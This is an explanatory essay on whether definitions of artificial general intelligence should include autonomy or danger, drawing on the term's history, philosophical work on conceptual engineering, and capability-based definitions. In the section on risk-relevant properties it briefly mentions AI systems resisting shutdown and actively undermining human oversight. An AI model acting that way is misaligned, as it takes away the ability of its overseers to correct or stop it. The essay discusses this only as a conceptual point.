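# Should the definition of artificial general intelligence include autonomy or danger?

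## The question and the properties in dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, artificial intelligence that can do most of the intellectual work people can do, as opposed to a single task such as playing chess. Some definitions mention only what a system can do, including the one Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) propose in *A Definition of AGI*. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports it, an AGI is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, included independence in its 2018 charter, which defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR's *AGI*, an overview by an organisation that tests AI models, lists that wording beside several others, including one based on $100 billion in profits.

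In public discussion the term often carries a threat as well. Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, describe a deluge of warnings since September 2026 that machines will reach AGI by the end of the decade, go rogue and perhaps destroy humanity. (They think the alarm misplaced.)

The question is whether the definition of artificial general intelligence should include autonomy, danger, or neither. A dictionary cannot answer it, because people already use the term in all these ways. Better AI systems will not settle it either. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment (2026)* gives the example of a 2023 paper that claimed to find "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. Critics and defenders largely agreed about what the model did, but disagreed about whether that amounted to general intelligence. The remaining question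 is how the term ought to be used and for what purpose, which is the kind of question philosophers call conceptual engineering.

### Origin of the term

The earliest known use of the term is in a paper about war, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, wrote it for a nanotechnology conference in 1997. Gubrud (1997) argued that self-copying factories, or any arms industry that advanced AI could run without people, would destabilise a confrontation between roughly equal powers, because each side would fear falling behind in a build-up that might take days.

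Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that are at least as complex and fast as the human brain, can gain general knowledge and reason with it, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious or have any competence that their work did not require.

The word "usable" fits the rest of the paper, in which Gubrud's systems are instruments and much of the danger comes from their obedience. Human workers and soldiers tire, make mistakes and sometimes refuse to fight. A government that replaced them with machines would have a war machine that it could order into action "without delay or resistance". Gubrud mentioned the argument that machines will inevitably escape human control, but found it more frightening that a technology beyond human understanding might be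 committed to warfare and divided against itself. Danger is a theme throughout the paper, but the definition does not require it and includes military operations as a measure of what the machines can do.

The people who made the term popular did not know of this paper. In an August 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so Goertzel asked friends for something better, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel disliked the obvious alternative, "strong AI", because it implied that existing systems were weak and because philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. He liked the echo of the "g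 factor", the general ability that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests. He does not mention safety in his account of the choice.

In the opening chapter of *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, published at the end of 2006, Pennachin and Goertzel included autonomy in the definition of AGI. They described a program that solves complex problems in many domains and "controls itself autonomously, with its own thoughts, worries, feelings". One of their complaints about Soar, a well-known earlier project, was that its builders had made a disembodied problem-solving tool without real autonomy. But the same chapter lists five abilities that an AGI should have if it is to resemble human intelligence, and all five concern solving problems and learning, not self-direction. In a later introduction to the field, Wang and Goertzel described intelligence simply as a "general-purpose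 capability" and left the precise definition of AGI as one of the questions for the field to study.

Within about a decade, the term had acquired three senses: one based on military and industrial usefulness, one that required something like an independent mind, and one that required only breadth. Hardly anyone had reason to mind the differences. According to Pei Wang's Temple University page on the field, *Artificial General Intelligence*, the first AGI workshop, in 2006, drew around 40 researchers, who continued their work without agreeing on a definition.

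The stakes of defining AGI have since grown. According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), the term has directed trillions of dollars in investment, while its meaning has shifted so much that, depending on the definition, either AGI arrived several years ago or AI still lacks essential faculties. Lawmakers and companies have written the term into bills and contracts, where it can determine legal obligations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement among forecasters about when AGI will arrive to differences over what would count as its arrival. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that when Nvidia's head and OpenAI's president announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, neither specified a definition or a test.

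### Capability, autonomy, propensity, hazard and risk

*Capability* is what a system can do when someone asks it to and equips it properly. *Propensity* is what it tends to do in given conditions. For example, a language model may be able to write a computer virus but refuse nearly every request for one.

*Autonomy* is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out steps towards a goal without human direction. It depends a good deal on the operator, who decides whether and for how long the model may run programs, and whether a person must approve each step.

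Autonomy is easy to confuse with the ability to work alone. METR, for its own purposes, reserves the term "AGI" for AI that automates nearly all non-physical work to an expert's standard, even complicated projects that last for months. This definition doesn't include the word "autonomous", but a system that needed a new instruction at every step couldn't automate a project of several months. A definition can therefore require that a system be *able* to work without direction, without requiring that it ever do so. How much people who define AGI by capability disagree with people who want to include autonomy depends largely on whether the second group wants to require only this ability or actual work without direction.

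A *hazard* is a property or thing that has the potential to cause harm. *Risk* is the likelihood and severity of that harm, given exposure and safeguards. Caustic drain cleaner, for example, is a hazard because it can burn skin and destroy an eye. The same liquid poses little risk in a locked cupboard with the key out of reach, but a serious risk in an open bottle on the kitchen floor near a toddler.

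This difference matters to anyone who wants danger in the definition of AGI. If the definition depended on risk, a system could become an AGI, or cease to be one, because its access controls changed. A model on an isolated computer with three vetted users might not count as AGI, while an identical copy open to the public might. A definition based on hazard would treat the two copies alike, but it would be harder to apply to a model that developers have trained to refuse certain requests. The refusals are part of the model, whereas a cupboard door is not part of the drain cleaner stored behind it. Whether such training reduces the hazard or only the risk is open to argument, especially if a user can retrain the model or persuade it to comply.

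Autonomy, dangerous skills and resistance to shutdown are *risk-relevant properties*, meaning that they raise the likelihood or severity of harm. They don't all contribute to the same harms. One severe risk that METR associates with AGI is that a system gives expertise to a person who intends to use biological weapons. A system that only answers questions could be enough for this. Loss of control can happen because people passively give up oversight or because an AI system actively undermines it. In the second case, the harm comes from the system's own conduct.

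### How danger can enter a definition

Suppose engineers build a system that outperforms people at every kind of intellectual work, and then prove that it cannot cause serious harm. Is it an AGI?

If danger is a *constitutive property* of AGI, a system must be dangerous to count as AGI, and a harmless system is not AGI whatever else it can do. The word "poison" works this way. A substance that harms nobody at any dose is not a poison, even if it resembles arsenic in every other respect.

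Danger can also influence where a *threshold* is set without being part of the definition. Drink-driving laws, for example, limit the alcohol in a driver's blood, and legislators choose the limit because of how alcohol affects driving. A driver over the limit has broken the law even if they would have got home safely. A definition of AGI could similarly use a measure such as capability and set the threshold at the level where serious harm becomes feasible. A harmless system above that threshold would still count as an AGI.

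Another option is to give danger a separate *hazard label*, a term for the dangerous members of a class whose definition doesn't mention danger. For example, the definition of a snake doesn't mention venom, and people use "venomous snake" for the ones to avoid. A harmless system would again count as an AGI, but without the hazard label.

A danger-based threshold and a hazard label have different effects when the facts about danger change. If researchers found that serious harm was feasible at a lower level of capability than anyone had thought, the threshold for AGI should move down, and some systems would immediately become AGIs. With a hazard label, the class of AGIs would stay the same, but more of its members would get the label.

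Much of the dispute conflates claims about what AGI would be like with claims about what the term means. "AGI is dangerous" is an empirical claim if the definition leaves danger out, and Hattiangadi and colleagues can contest the apocalyptic version of it with evidence. If the definition includes danger, the sentence is true by definition and leaves open whether anyone will ever build such a system. Two people can therefore argue over it at length while one is making a forecast and the other is proposing how to use a word. The mention of military operations in Gubrud's definition is closer to a threshold than to a requirement that AGI be dangerous, though readers may mistake it for the latter. Gubrud chose the point at which machines can stand in for human brains because the arms race would change at that point.

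The same distinctions apply to autonomy, but people can require it for different reasons. Pennachin and Goertzel required it because they wanted to build a mind. Someone else might require it because systems that act alone are harder to stop. Both definitions could have the same wording, but evidence that autonomous systems are easy to stop would undercut only the safety reason. Even requiring autonomy for safety reasons does not make danger part of the definition, since a harmless autonomous system could still meet it.

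### Four test systems

Definitions are easier to judge when they have to classify something. Four systems will serve.

One is a very able language model that only answers questions. It writes, calculates, explains and advises at an expert level in most fields, and does nothing between questions. Another is the same model run as an agent. The operator gives it a goal, a computer, internet access and other tools, and leaves it to work for days. The underlying model is the same in both cases, which raises the question of what the word "system" covers. Set-up can make a large difference to performance. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. In this test, a system must explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal for itself.

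Another example is a narrow tool that designs proteins. A scientist specifies a shape or function, and the tool proposes a chain of amino acids to match. A related tool, AlphaFold, predicts a protein's shape from its chain, and does so better than any human scientist, according to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*. The design tool can do nothing else, but it could still be dangerous because some proteins are potent toxins.

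The last is a robotic lawn mower. It chooses its route, avoids the flower beds, returns to its charger and starts again the next morning while its owner is at work.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists eight notions of generality in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system handles and its performance on tasks absent from its training. Variety of tasks is enough for the comparison here. It is independent of how well the system performs. In Musser's example, pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general.

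| System | Capability | Generality | Autonomy | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that only answers questions | Very high | High | Very low | High, through its users |
| Same model as an agent with tools | Very high | High | High | High, through its users and its own actions |
| Protein-design tool | Very high in one field | Very low | Very low | High in one field, through its users |
| Robotic lawn mower | Low | Very low | High within one job | Low (it has blades) |

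These scores are rough judgments, and someone who thinks a mower merely follows its program would give it a lower score for autonomy. The hazard column excludes locks, user checks and other outside safeguards, which belong under risk. A system can be high in autonomy or hazard without being high in both. The protein tool has almost no autonomy and a good deal of hazard, and the mower is the reverse. Capability and hazard seem more closely linked, but this is partly because of the examples chosen. A chess program that beats every grandmaster would score very high for capability in its one field and pose no hazard.

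There are four main positions on which of these properties belong in the definition. The first defines AGI by capability alone, with generality as part of capability. The second also requires autonomy, meaning that the system must pursue goals without step-by-step human direction. The third includes danger, either as a defining property or as the consideration that sets the threshold for AGI. The fourth gives autonomy and danger separate labels, or drops the term AGI in favour of more specific ones.

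## How philosophers judge and redesign concepts

Anyone who wants to improve a concept needs a standard for judging whether one use of a word is better than another. Most discussions of these standards start with Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher of logic and science, who set out four criteria in the opening chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950).

### Carnap's explication

Carnap used the word *explication* to mean replacing a vague concept with a more exact one that serves some theory. In *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, Brun (2015) divides this into two steps. First, people clarify in ordinary language which concept they mean, by giving cases where the word plainly applies and cases where it doesn't, and by choosing one sense if it is ambiguous. Someone explicating "true", for instance, might put aside its sense in "a true democracy". Then they state explicit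 rules for the new concept in the vocabulary of the theory that will use it. Because the original concept was vague, no replacement can be uniquely correct, though some will be more satisfactory than others.

Carnap's criteria for a new concept are similarity to the old one, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Scientists should be able to use the new concept in most of the cases where people used the old one, although Carnap permitted "considerable differences". Its rules should be exact, and it should be fruitful, meaning that scientists can state many general laws with it, or logicians many theorems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, simplicity matters only when choosing between candidates that already satisfy the other three criteria.

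One of Carnap's standard examples was the concept of a fish. The everyday concept is good enough for a fishmonger, and people once counted whales under it. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes whales. Carnap called the new concept "piscis", which means roughly a cold-blooded vertebrate that lives in water. He admitted that it does poorly on similarity. Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, quote his remark that the two concepts "do not even approximately coincide". Zoologists accepted the mismatch because they could make many more general statements about the animals in the new class. A whale breathes air, suckles its young and keeps its body warm, so much of what is true of trout and herring is false of whales.

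Another of his examples was replacing the categories "cold", "warm" and "hot" with temperature, which is a scale. Similarity is high, since things that feel warmer usually have a higher temperature. Temperature is also much more exact, because a thermometer can distinguish two baths that differ by a few hundredths of a degree. And it is fruitful, since it appears in many laws, including those that relate the pressure and volume of a gas.

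A temperature reading doesn't measure danger, even though burns are one of the main reasons people care how hot something is. Plumbers address the danger separately by setting a maximum temperature for taps, as legislators do for alcohol in a driver's blood. This looks like a good model for defining AGI by capability alone, provided that general capability, like temperature, turns out to figure in many scientific laws. Nobody can use Carnap's criteria to determine in advance whether it will.

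Dutilh Novaes and Reck point out that two of the criteria conflict. A new concept that matched the old one perfectly would reveal nothing that the old one didn't, so some mismatch is intended. They also think that exactness matters less than it first appears, because its value lies in helping people make discoveries. For example, the definition of AGI as a system that earns $100 billion in profits is very exact, but it is hard to think of a law about minds or machines that would include that sum.

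Similarity to existing usage can't settle whether the definition of AGI should include autonomy, because some established uses of the term include it and others don't. The decision therefore depends mostly on fruitfulness, which for Carnap meant usefulness to science. A definition meant to protect people from harm has a different aim. Brun allows for this by treating explication as one kind of conceptual redesign, the kind that serves theories. Redesign for other purposes can follow the same steps but must meet different criteria.

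### Asking what a concept is for

In *Gender and Race*, Haslanger (2000) distinguished several things a person might want to know when asking "What is knowledge?" They might want an account of the concept people already have. They might want to know what kind of thing in the world, if any, people refer to when they talk about knowledge. Or they might ask why anyone needs such a concept and which one would best serve that need. Haslanger took this last approach to gender and race, and later called it *ameliorative*.

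Haslanger wanted concepts that would be effective tools against injustice. She therefore defined a woman as someone in a subordinate social position that society assigns on the basis of sex. By this definition, a female person whom nobody subordinates is not a woman, and Haslanger accepted that consequence. *The 'Should' in Conceptual Engineering* (Simion, 2018) quotes her hope that feminism will "bring about a day when there are no more women", by which Haslanger meant an end to the subordination.

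Haslanger put a harm into the definition, so that ending the harm would leave nothing in the category. A definition of AGI that included danger would work the same way. If engineers made every such system safe, they would have abolished AGI. That sounds odd, but Haslanger's example shows that oddness alone doesn't refute a definition if the definition helps people see and fight the harm. She expected people with other concerns to need other definitions, and didn't present hers as the only acceptable ones.

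She did set conditions for attaching a redesigned concept to an ordinary word. The word should keep its central functions, such as helping to explain the main phenomena people used it to describe. She also set a political condition, which she found harder to state in general terms. It concerns whether the goals are acceptable, whether the values behind them are justified, and what effects the change would have, including unintended ones. A definition of AGI adopted to make people careful could fail this condition if it mainly made them panic.

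Other philosophers have tried to define a concept's purpose more precisely. Amie Thomasson recommends working out what function a concept has served, asking whether people still want something with that function, and only then looking for a better design. Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp borrow an account of function from biology. On this account, a heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood explains why animals continue to have hearts. Likewise, a concept's function is the benefit that explains why people have kept using it.

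This account gives an awkward result for AGI. Goertzel and Pennachin wanted a title for a book, and the term then helped a small group of researchers find one another. Something else may keep it in use now. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the term spread more widely as a banner for marketing and fundraising, and acquired testable content only afterwards. If so, the benefit that keeps the term in use goes largely to people raising money, and others have little reason to preserve that function.

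Matthieu Queloz raises the related question of why anyone should accept a concept that a conceptual engineer recommends. Greater precision is a reason only for people who already want precision. Queloz answers that a new concept has authority when it serves its users' present concerns, whatever function its predecessor had. An investor, a safety researcher and an official drafting a law have different concerns, so a definition of AGI that has authority for one of them may have none for the others.

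### When practical benefits are the wrong reason

Simion argues that conceptual engineers have been too modest in one way and too permissive in another. They usually begin by finding a defect in a concept. But if changing a perfectly good concept would improve people's lives, that is a reason to change it, just as a person can have a reason to give to charity without having done anything wrong. This principle, however, seems to permit far too many changes.

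Simion's example is the concept of a deer, which includes roe deer, red deer and several other kinds. Suppose that this is a good biological concept, but that hunting and conservation laws treat all deer alike and so fail to protect roe deer, which are more vulnerable than the others. Some people might say that zoologists should stop counting roe deer as deer, because moral reasons outweigh others. Simion then supposes that excluding red deer from the concept would somehow help bumblebees live longer, and that farmers would profit from the extra pollination. That benefit is real, but it seems the wrong kind of reason to decide that a red deer isn't a deer. She concludes that people should improve a concept only when doing so causes no *epistemic loss*, meaning no loss in their ability to know and understand the world.

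Podosky (2018), in *Ideology and normativity*, replies that this limit would forbid some important projects, because people sometimes redesign a social concept to change society. The new concept may describe the present badly, but Podosky would permit this if using the concept can change the world so that the concept becomes accurate in time. For example, if officials and neighbours begin to treat a group of people as citizens, the description of them as citizens may become true even if it was false at first.

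This exception probably does not help anyone who wants danger in the definition of AGI. Calling a harmless system dangerous, or refusing to call it an AGI, does not change what it can do. The exception may be more relevant to autonomy, since companies that think AGI must be autonomous might build more autonomous systems. But few people who worry about autonomy would count that as a success.

Simion's limit is a weaker obstacle than it may seem, because her argument starts from a concept stipulated to group things as nature does. The rival senses of AGI have no record of doing that. Her deer example also has an easier solution, since lawmakers could write "roe deer" in the hunting law and leave the zoological concept unchanged. A hazard label takes the same approach, and it avoids any epistemic loss as long as lawmakers can and will use the extra term.

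### Changing the subject

The Oxford philosopher Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that explication often doesn't solve the original problem. As Schroeder and Preston (2019) recount in *Explication, Description and Enlightenment*, he compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says they wish they understood the human heart. He accepted exact concepts for use in science, but argued that for philosophers to offer them to people puzzled by everyday concepts was "to change the subject".

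Carnap answered that people often mistakenly believe they know how to use an everyday concept, and that hard cases reveal their confusion. Schroeder and Preston are not persuaded. They think a concept can be adequate even if it doesn't settle some philosopher's thought experiment. For instance, we can't use our concept of personal identity to determine who is who after a machine has turned one person into two exact copies, but no such machines exist, and the concept suits the lives people lead.

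They also pose a dilemma for Patrick Maher, a later defender of Carnap. If the new concept differs substantially from the old one, an answer that uses it doesn't answer the old question. If the two hardly differ, replacing the old concept was pointless.

The philosopher W. V. Quine had suggested a way to keep the subject the same while changing the concept. On his view, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* describes it, the replacement need only serve the purposes that made the original worth having. His example was the ordered pair in mathematics. What mathematicians need is that two pairs are identical exactly when their first members are identical and their second members are too:

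(x, y) = (z, w) only if x = z and y = w.

Several quite different ways of building pairs out of sets have this property, and any of them will do. It doesn't matter which comes closest to what people meant by "pair."

Strawson's objection has some force for AGI. A person who asks whether AGI will be dangerous may want to know what will happen to their children, and a definition based on test scores doesn't address that. But Schroeder and Preston's defence of vague concepts is harder to make for AGI than for personal identity. The term is only a few decades old, it began among specialists, and people have since created the hard cases themselves by making laws and payments depend on it.

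Even a good redesign may not catch on. Herman Cappelen doubts that anyone controls what words mean. He holds that meaning depends on much outside a speaker's head, including the word's history, other speakers' habits and facts about the world. Nobody understands how these combine well enough to steer the result, though Cappelen thinks people should keep trying. In the philosophy of language, "Madagascar" is a standard example of a word whose meaning changed by mistake. It seems to have referred to part of the African mainland until European travellers took it for the name of the island, and their usage eventually became correct.

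Gubrud could not control what "AGI" came to mean, since the people who made the term popular had never heard of his definition. Institutions have more power over their own vocabulary. A parliament can define a word for a single law, and astronomers voted on a definition of "planet" in 2006, but neither can make everyone else follow. Simion and Kelp are more hopeful than Cappelen, partly because they recommend introducing new concepts over revising old ones. This is a practical reason for giving autonomous or dangerous systems new labels, which would have less established usage to overcome.

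### Disputes about how to use a word

People often argue about how a word should be used without saying that they are doing so. David Plunkett and Timothy Sundell call such an argument a *metalinguistic negotiation*. Suppose two sports fans agree on every fact about the racehorse Secretariat. One says that Secretariat was among the greatest athletes of the twentieth century, and the other replies that a horse can't be an athlete. A dictionary wouldn't end the argument, because the fans are arguing about how "athlete" should be used. They care because people honour athletes, and they disagree about whether a horse should share in that honour.

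The argument over "sparks" of AGI fits this description. A simple way to test whether such a dispute is about more than vocabulary is to offer each side its own word, say "AGI-1" for systems with broad capability and "AGI-2" for those that also act independently. If both sides accept, they were only using "AGI" to mean different things. If they still fight over which of them may use plain "AGI", then both want something that comes with the word, such as money, public attention or legal force.

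### Concepts that describe and evaluate at once

Bernard Williams used the word *thick* for concepts that combine description with evaluation. Calling an act treacherous both describes what the person did and condemns it. "Wrong" is thin by comparison, because calling an act wrong condemns it without describing much of what happened. The description and evaluation in a thick concept can be hard to separate. Williams thought that outsiders could learn to apply a word like "treacherous" to new cases only by grasping its evaluative point, though they need not share the values behind it.

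*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that the word "intelligence" also both describes and praises. It relies on W. B. Gallie's 1956 account of essentially contested concepts, whose correct use people dispute without end because they combine description and praise. The paper leaves open whether intelligence meets all of Gallie's conditions, but argues that the dispute over AGI persists because of this combination, not because the field is young.

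Danger is even more obviously a matter of values. Whether a liquid burns skin is a question of fact, but someone has to judge which losses count as serious harm. One might conclude that a definition of AGI that mentions danger is unfit for scientific use.

Anna Alexandrova, who studies the science of well-being, uses the term *mixed claims* for empirical hypotheses in which at least one variable depends on a value judgment. "Long commutes reduce well-being" is a mixed claim, because nobody can measure well-being without some view of what makes a life go well. Alexandrova thinks scientists should keep such claims, since a value-free substitute would no longer be about well-being. But she worries that researchers will impose contested values on other people, or fail to notice that they are relying on values at all.

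She therefore proposes that researchers make the value judgments in their measures explicit and check whether a result still holds for people who would judge differently. Where it doesn't, they should consult the people concerned, including those whose lives the research is about.

A definition of AGI that included a capacity for serious harm could meet these conditions more easily for some harms than for others. Nearly everyone would count the deaths of millions of people as a serious harm. The disappearance of office work is a disaster to some and progress to others, so a definition that included it would need much wider consultation. Definitions that leave out danger also reflect values. For example, OpenAI's charter mentions "economically valuable work", which gives little weight to a parent's unpaid care for a child, however hard that care would be for a machine to match.

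### A framework for judging definitions of AGI

In June 2026 J. E. Aguilera Briones, a researcher at the Universidad Internacional de Investigación México, applied conceptual engineering to AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* sets out a procedure, DAF-AGI, for judging other people's definitions rather than proposing a new one.

The procedure starts from the function of the definition, and Aguilera Briones considers four. *Adjudication* means letting independent and competent people settle whether a given system is an AGI, even when interested parties would prefer a particular verdict. *Coordination* requires only a shared vocabulary, so the definition can be fairly vague. For *forecasting*, a definition should support well-calibrated predictions and ideally be tied to a measurable trend. *Risk-gating* means triggering protective action early and accepting some false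 alarms. Aguilera Briones chose adjudication because contractual rights and regulations that depend on AGI take effect through a public yes-or-no decision.

Five criteria follow from that choice, and Aguilera Briones scored definitions as low, partial or high on each. One of the definitions comes from *Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework that grades systems by performance and generality and has a separate scale for autonomy. Another comes from the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in learning unfamiliar tasks and developed the ARC-AGI tests to measure it.

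| Criterion | What earns a high score | OpenAI's charter | *Levels of AGI* | Hendrycks and colleagues | Chollet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operationalizability | A stated test or threshold whose result others could reproduce | Partial | Partial | High | High |
| Generality | A required range of domains, fixed in advance, or success on tasks the system was not prepared for | Partial | High | High | High |
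| Explicitness on autonomy | A clear statement that autonomy is necessary, excluded or a matter of degree, with conditions an evaluator can check | Partial | High | Partial | Partial |
| Reference standard | A precise basis of comparison, such as which humans and at which tasks | Partial | Partial | High | High |
| Procedural stability | A threshold fixed in advance, with a record of changes that keeps earlier results meaningful | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

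Aguilera Briones also scored a composite of popular claims that AI equals or beats people at most intellectual tasks. It got a partial score for operationalizability and a low score on every other criterion, mainly because whoever makes such a claim can choose the tasks and the humans after seeing the results. Aguilera Briones gives no total score, because adding up the columns would hide the disagreements the procedure is meant to expose.

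The autonomy criterion is neutral about whether an AGI must be autonomous. A definition under which answering prompts is enough can score as high as one that requires self-chosen goals, and a definition that doesn't address the question scores low. OpenAI's charter gets only a partial score despite the words "highly autonomous", because it gives no condition that an evaluator could check. Hendrycks and colleagues also get a partial score, because they imply that independent action isn't required but don't say outright whether performance in response to prompts is enough. This matters in practice because two honest evaluators using the same vague definition could disagree about whether a very able language model that only answers questions qualifies as AGI, without either being mistaken.

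Besides its scores, each definition gets an audit of the people and institutions behind it. The audit records who wrote the definition, who certifies that a system has met it, who has an interest in that verdict, whether outsiders can check or appeal against it, and who may change the definition and how openly. An interest doesn't make a definition false, and the audit gives no marks. For the charter, it records that OpenAI wrote the definition and could benefit from either verdict, since AGI's arrival may help it raise money while a delay may postpone regulation. The charter does not specify who should certify the result.

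Aguilera Briones tested the framework on an invented claim representing a common argument, that current systems are AGIs because they outperform a well-educated adult at many intellectual tasks. Only the performance-based approach could support the claim. *Levels of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues' definition and Chollet's did not, and the economic approach could not be applied without evidence about how much human labour AI had replaced. These verdicts rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so we can infer little from them about the systems of late 2026. The more lasting result is that "a well-educated adult" can be an easy or a demanding standard, depending on whether the system has to outperform the adult at selected tasks or match the adult across the full range of mental abilities.

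Aguilera Briones selected the definitions, did all the scoring and constructed the test claim, and acknowledges that nobody has yet checked whether other people applying the same rules would arrive at the same scores. Aguilera Briones also discloses standing to benefit professionally if governments take up the paper's wider argument that countries need the capacity to contest definitions written abroad. The scores are therefore best read as one informed person's judgments, though the criteria can still be useful to people who would score the definitions differently.

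The function chosen for the definition probably matters more than any of the scores. Aguilera Briones expects that people concerned with coordination, forecasting or risk-gating would weight the criteria differently, which could change the best definition. A forecaster might prefer a measure of how much paid work AI can do, because there are data to extrapolate. A court would want a fixed test and an independent certifier. An official responsible for preventing disasters might include autonomy or dangerous skills, and accept a definition that sometimes catches a harmless system. People with different positions on AGI may each be right about the definition they need.

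They would still be competing for one word, and a purpose can justify a category without justifying its name. If the official defined the category by hazard alone, it would include the protein-design tool, which does only one thing and which hardly anyone would call generally intelligent. The official may have good reason to regulate that tool, but calling it an AGI would fail Haslanger's condition that a redesigned word should keep its central functions, because the word would no longer distinguish general systems from narrow ones.

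## The case for defining AGI by capability alone

Generality separates AGI from something like the protein-design tool, so people who define AGI by capability have put most of their effort into measuring generality. They ask how many kinds of intellectual task a system can do and how well it does them. They treat how freely it should act and how much harm it could cause as separate questions, which the definition doesn't need to answer.

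### Legg and Hutter's formula

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, later worked with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter on a mathematical definition of intelligence for any kind of machine. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) first defines intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in many different environments.

An agent, in their sense, is anything that receives signals and sends others back. An environment is whatever it exchanges them with, such as a game or a maze. Some of the incoming signals are rewards, which are numbers that indicate how well the agent is doing. Legg and Hutter use rewards because they can't assume that every agent understands instructions. Dog trainers have the same problem and solve it with biscuits. No environment may pay out more than 1 in total, which keeps the sums finite. The formula is:

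Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there. The sum runs over every environment whose behaviour a computer program could describe. K(μ), the environment's complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simpler environments count more. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is preferable. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a longer formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

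Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that only two environments exist. In one, the agent has two buttons and earns a reward whenever it presses a different button from last time. Let its complexity be 3 bits, which gives it a weight of 1/8. The other is chess, at 10 bits and a weight of 1/1024. (The real rules would take far more.) A chess computer earns nothing from the buttons and everything available from chess. A simple learning program earns 90% of the reward from the buttons and 5% from chess. Their scores are:

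- Chess computer: (1/8 × 0) + (1/1024 × 1) ≈ 0.001
- Learning program: (1/8 × 0.9) + (1/1024 × 0.05) ≈ 0.113

The learning program scores more than a hundred times higher, even though the chess computer would easily beat it at chess. Legg and Hutter reach the same conclusion about Deep Blue, the IBM machine that defeated Garry Kasparov. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a strong player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

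Nobody can calculate a real machine's score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter accept this and compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant pattern of any kind, which nobody can fully check. If they defined it by a fixed list of tests instead, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter therefore prefer to keep their strong definition of intelligence and look for better tests of it.

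The weights are more open to criticism. They depend on which basic computing language is used to measure the length of programs, and changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher, though Legg and Hutter expect this to matter little for very capable agents. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor altogether. Legg and Hutter also concede that a human might not score much higher on the formula than some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for human senses. That would be awkward for a definition of AGI, since most people use the term for machines that match us.

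### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Legg and other researchers at Google DeepMind later proposed a definition based on comparison with people. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine existing definitions and replaced the single threshold with a grid. The grid rates a system on performance, or how well it does a task compared with humans, and on generality, or the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard.

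| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
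| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None |

To earn a level in the general column, a system must reach it on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, though it may do better on some. The comparison is with adults who have the relevant skill, so a machine's English essays are compared only with those of people fluent in English. The last column is now a historical record. Systems from around 2024 still reached only the emerging level, according to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), but that has little bearing on the models of late 2026. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who wrote that paper, also object that the grid treats generality as either present or absent. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that they prefer five degrees, based on the number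 and variety of tasks a system has mastered.

Autonomy has a separate scale of six levels: no AI, then AI as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert and a fully autonomous agent. These levels describe how a person and a system work together. Greater capability makes the higher levels possible, but the people in charge can choose a lower one. A hospital might own a system capable of running a ward but use it only as a consultant, leaving every decision to a doctor. If autonomy were part of the definition, whether the system was an AGI would depend partly on how the hospital chose to use it.

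Morris and colleagues propose a related principle, that a definition should depend on a system's potential and not on its deployment. A system that has demonstrated the required abilities is an AGI even if the law or a cautious owner keeps it out of use. Otherwise, a ban on deploying AGI would make it impossible for AGI to exist, however capable laboratory systems became.

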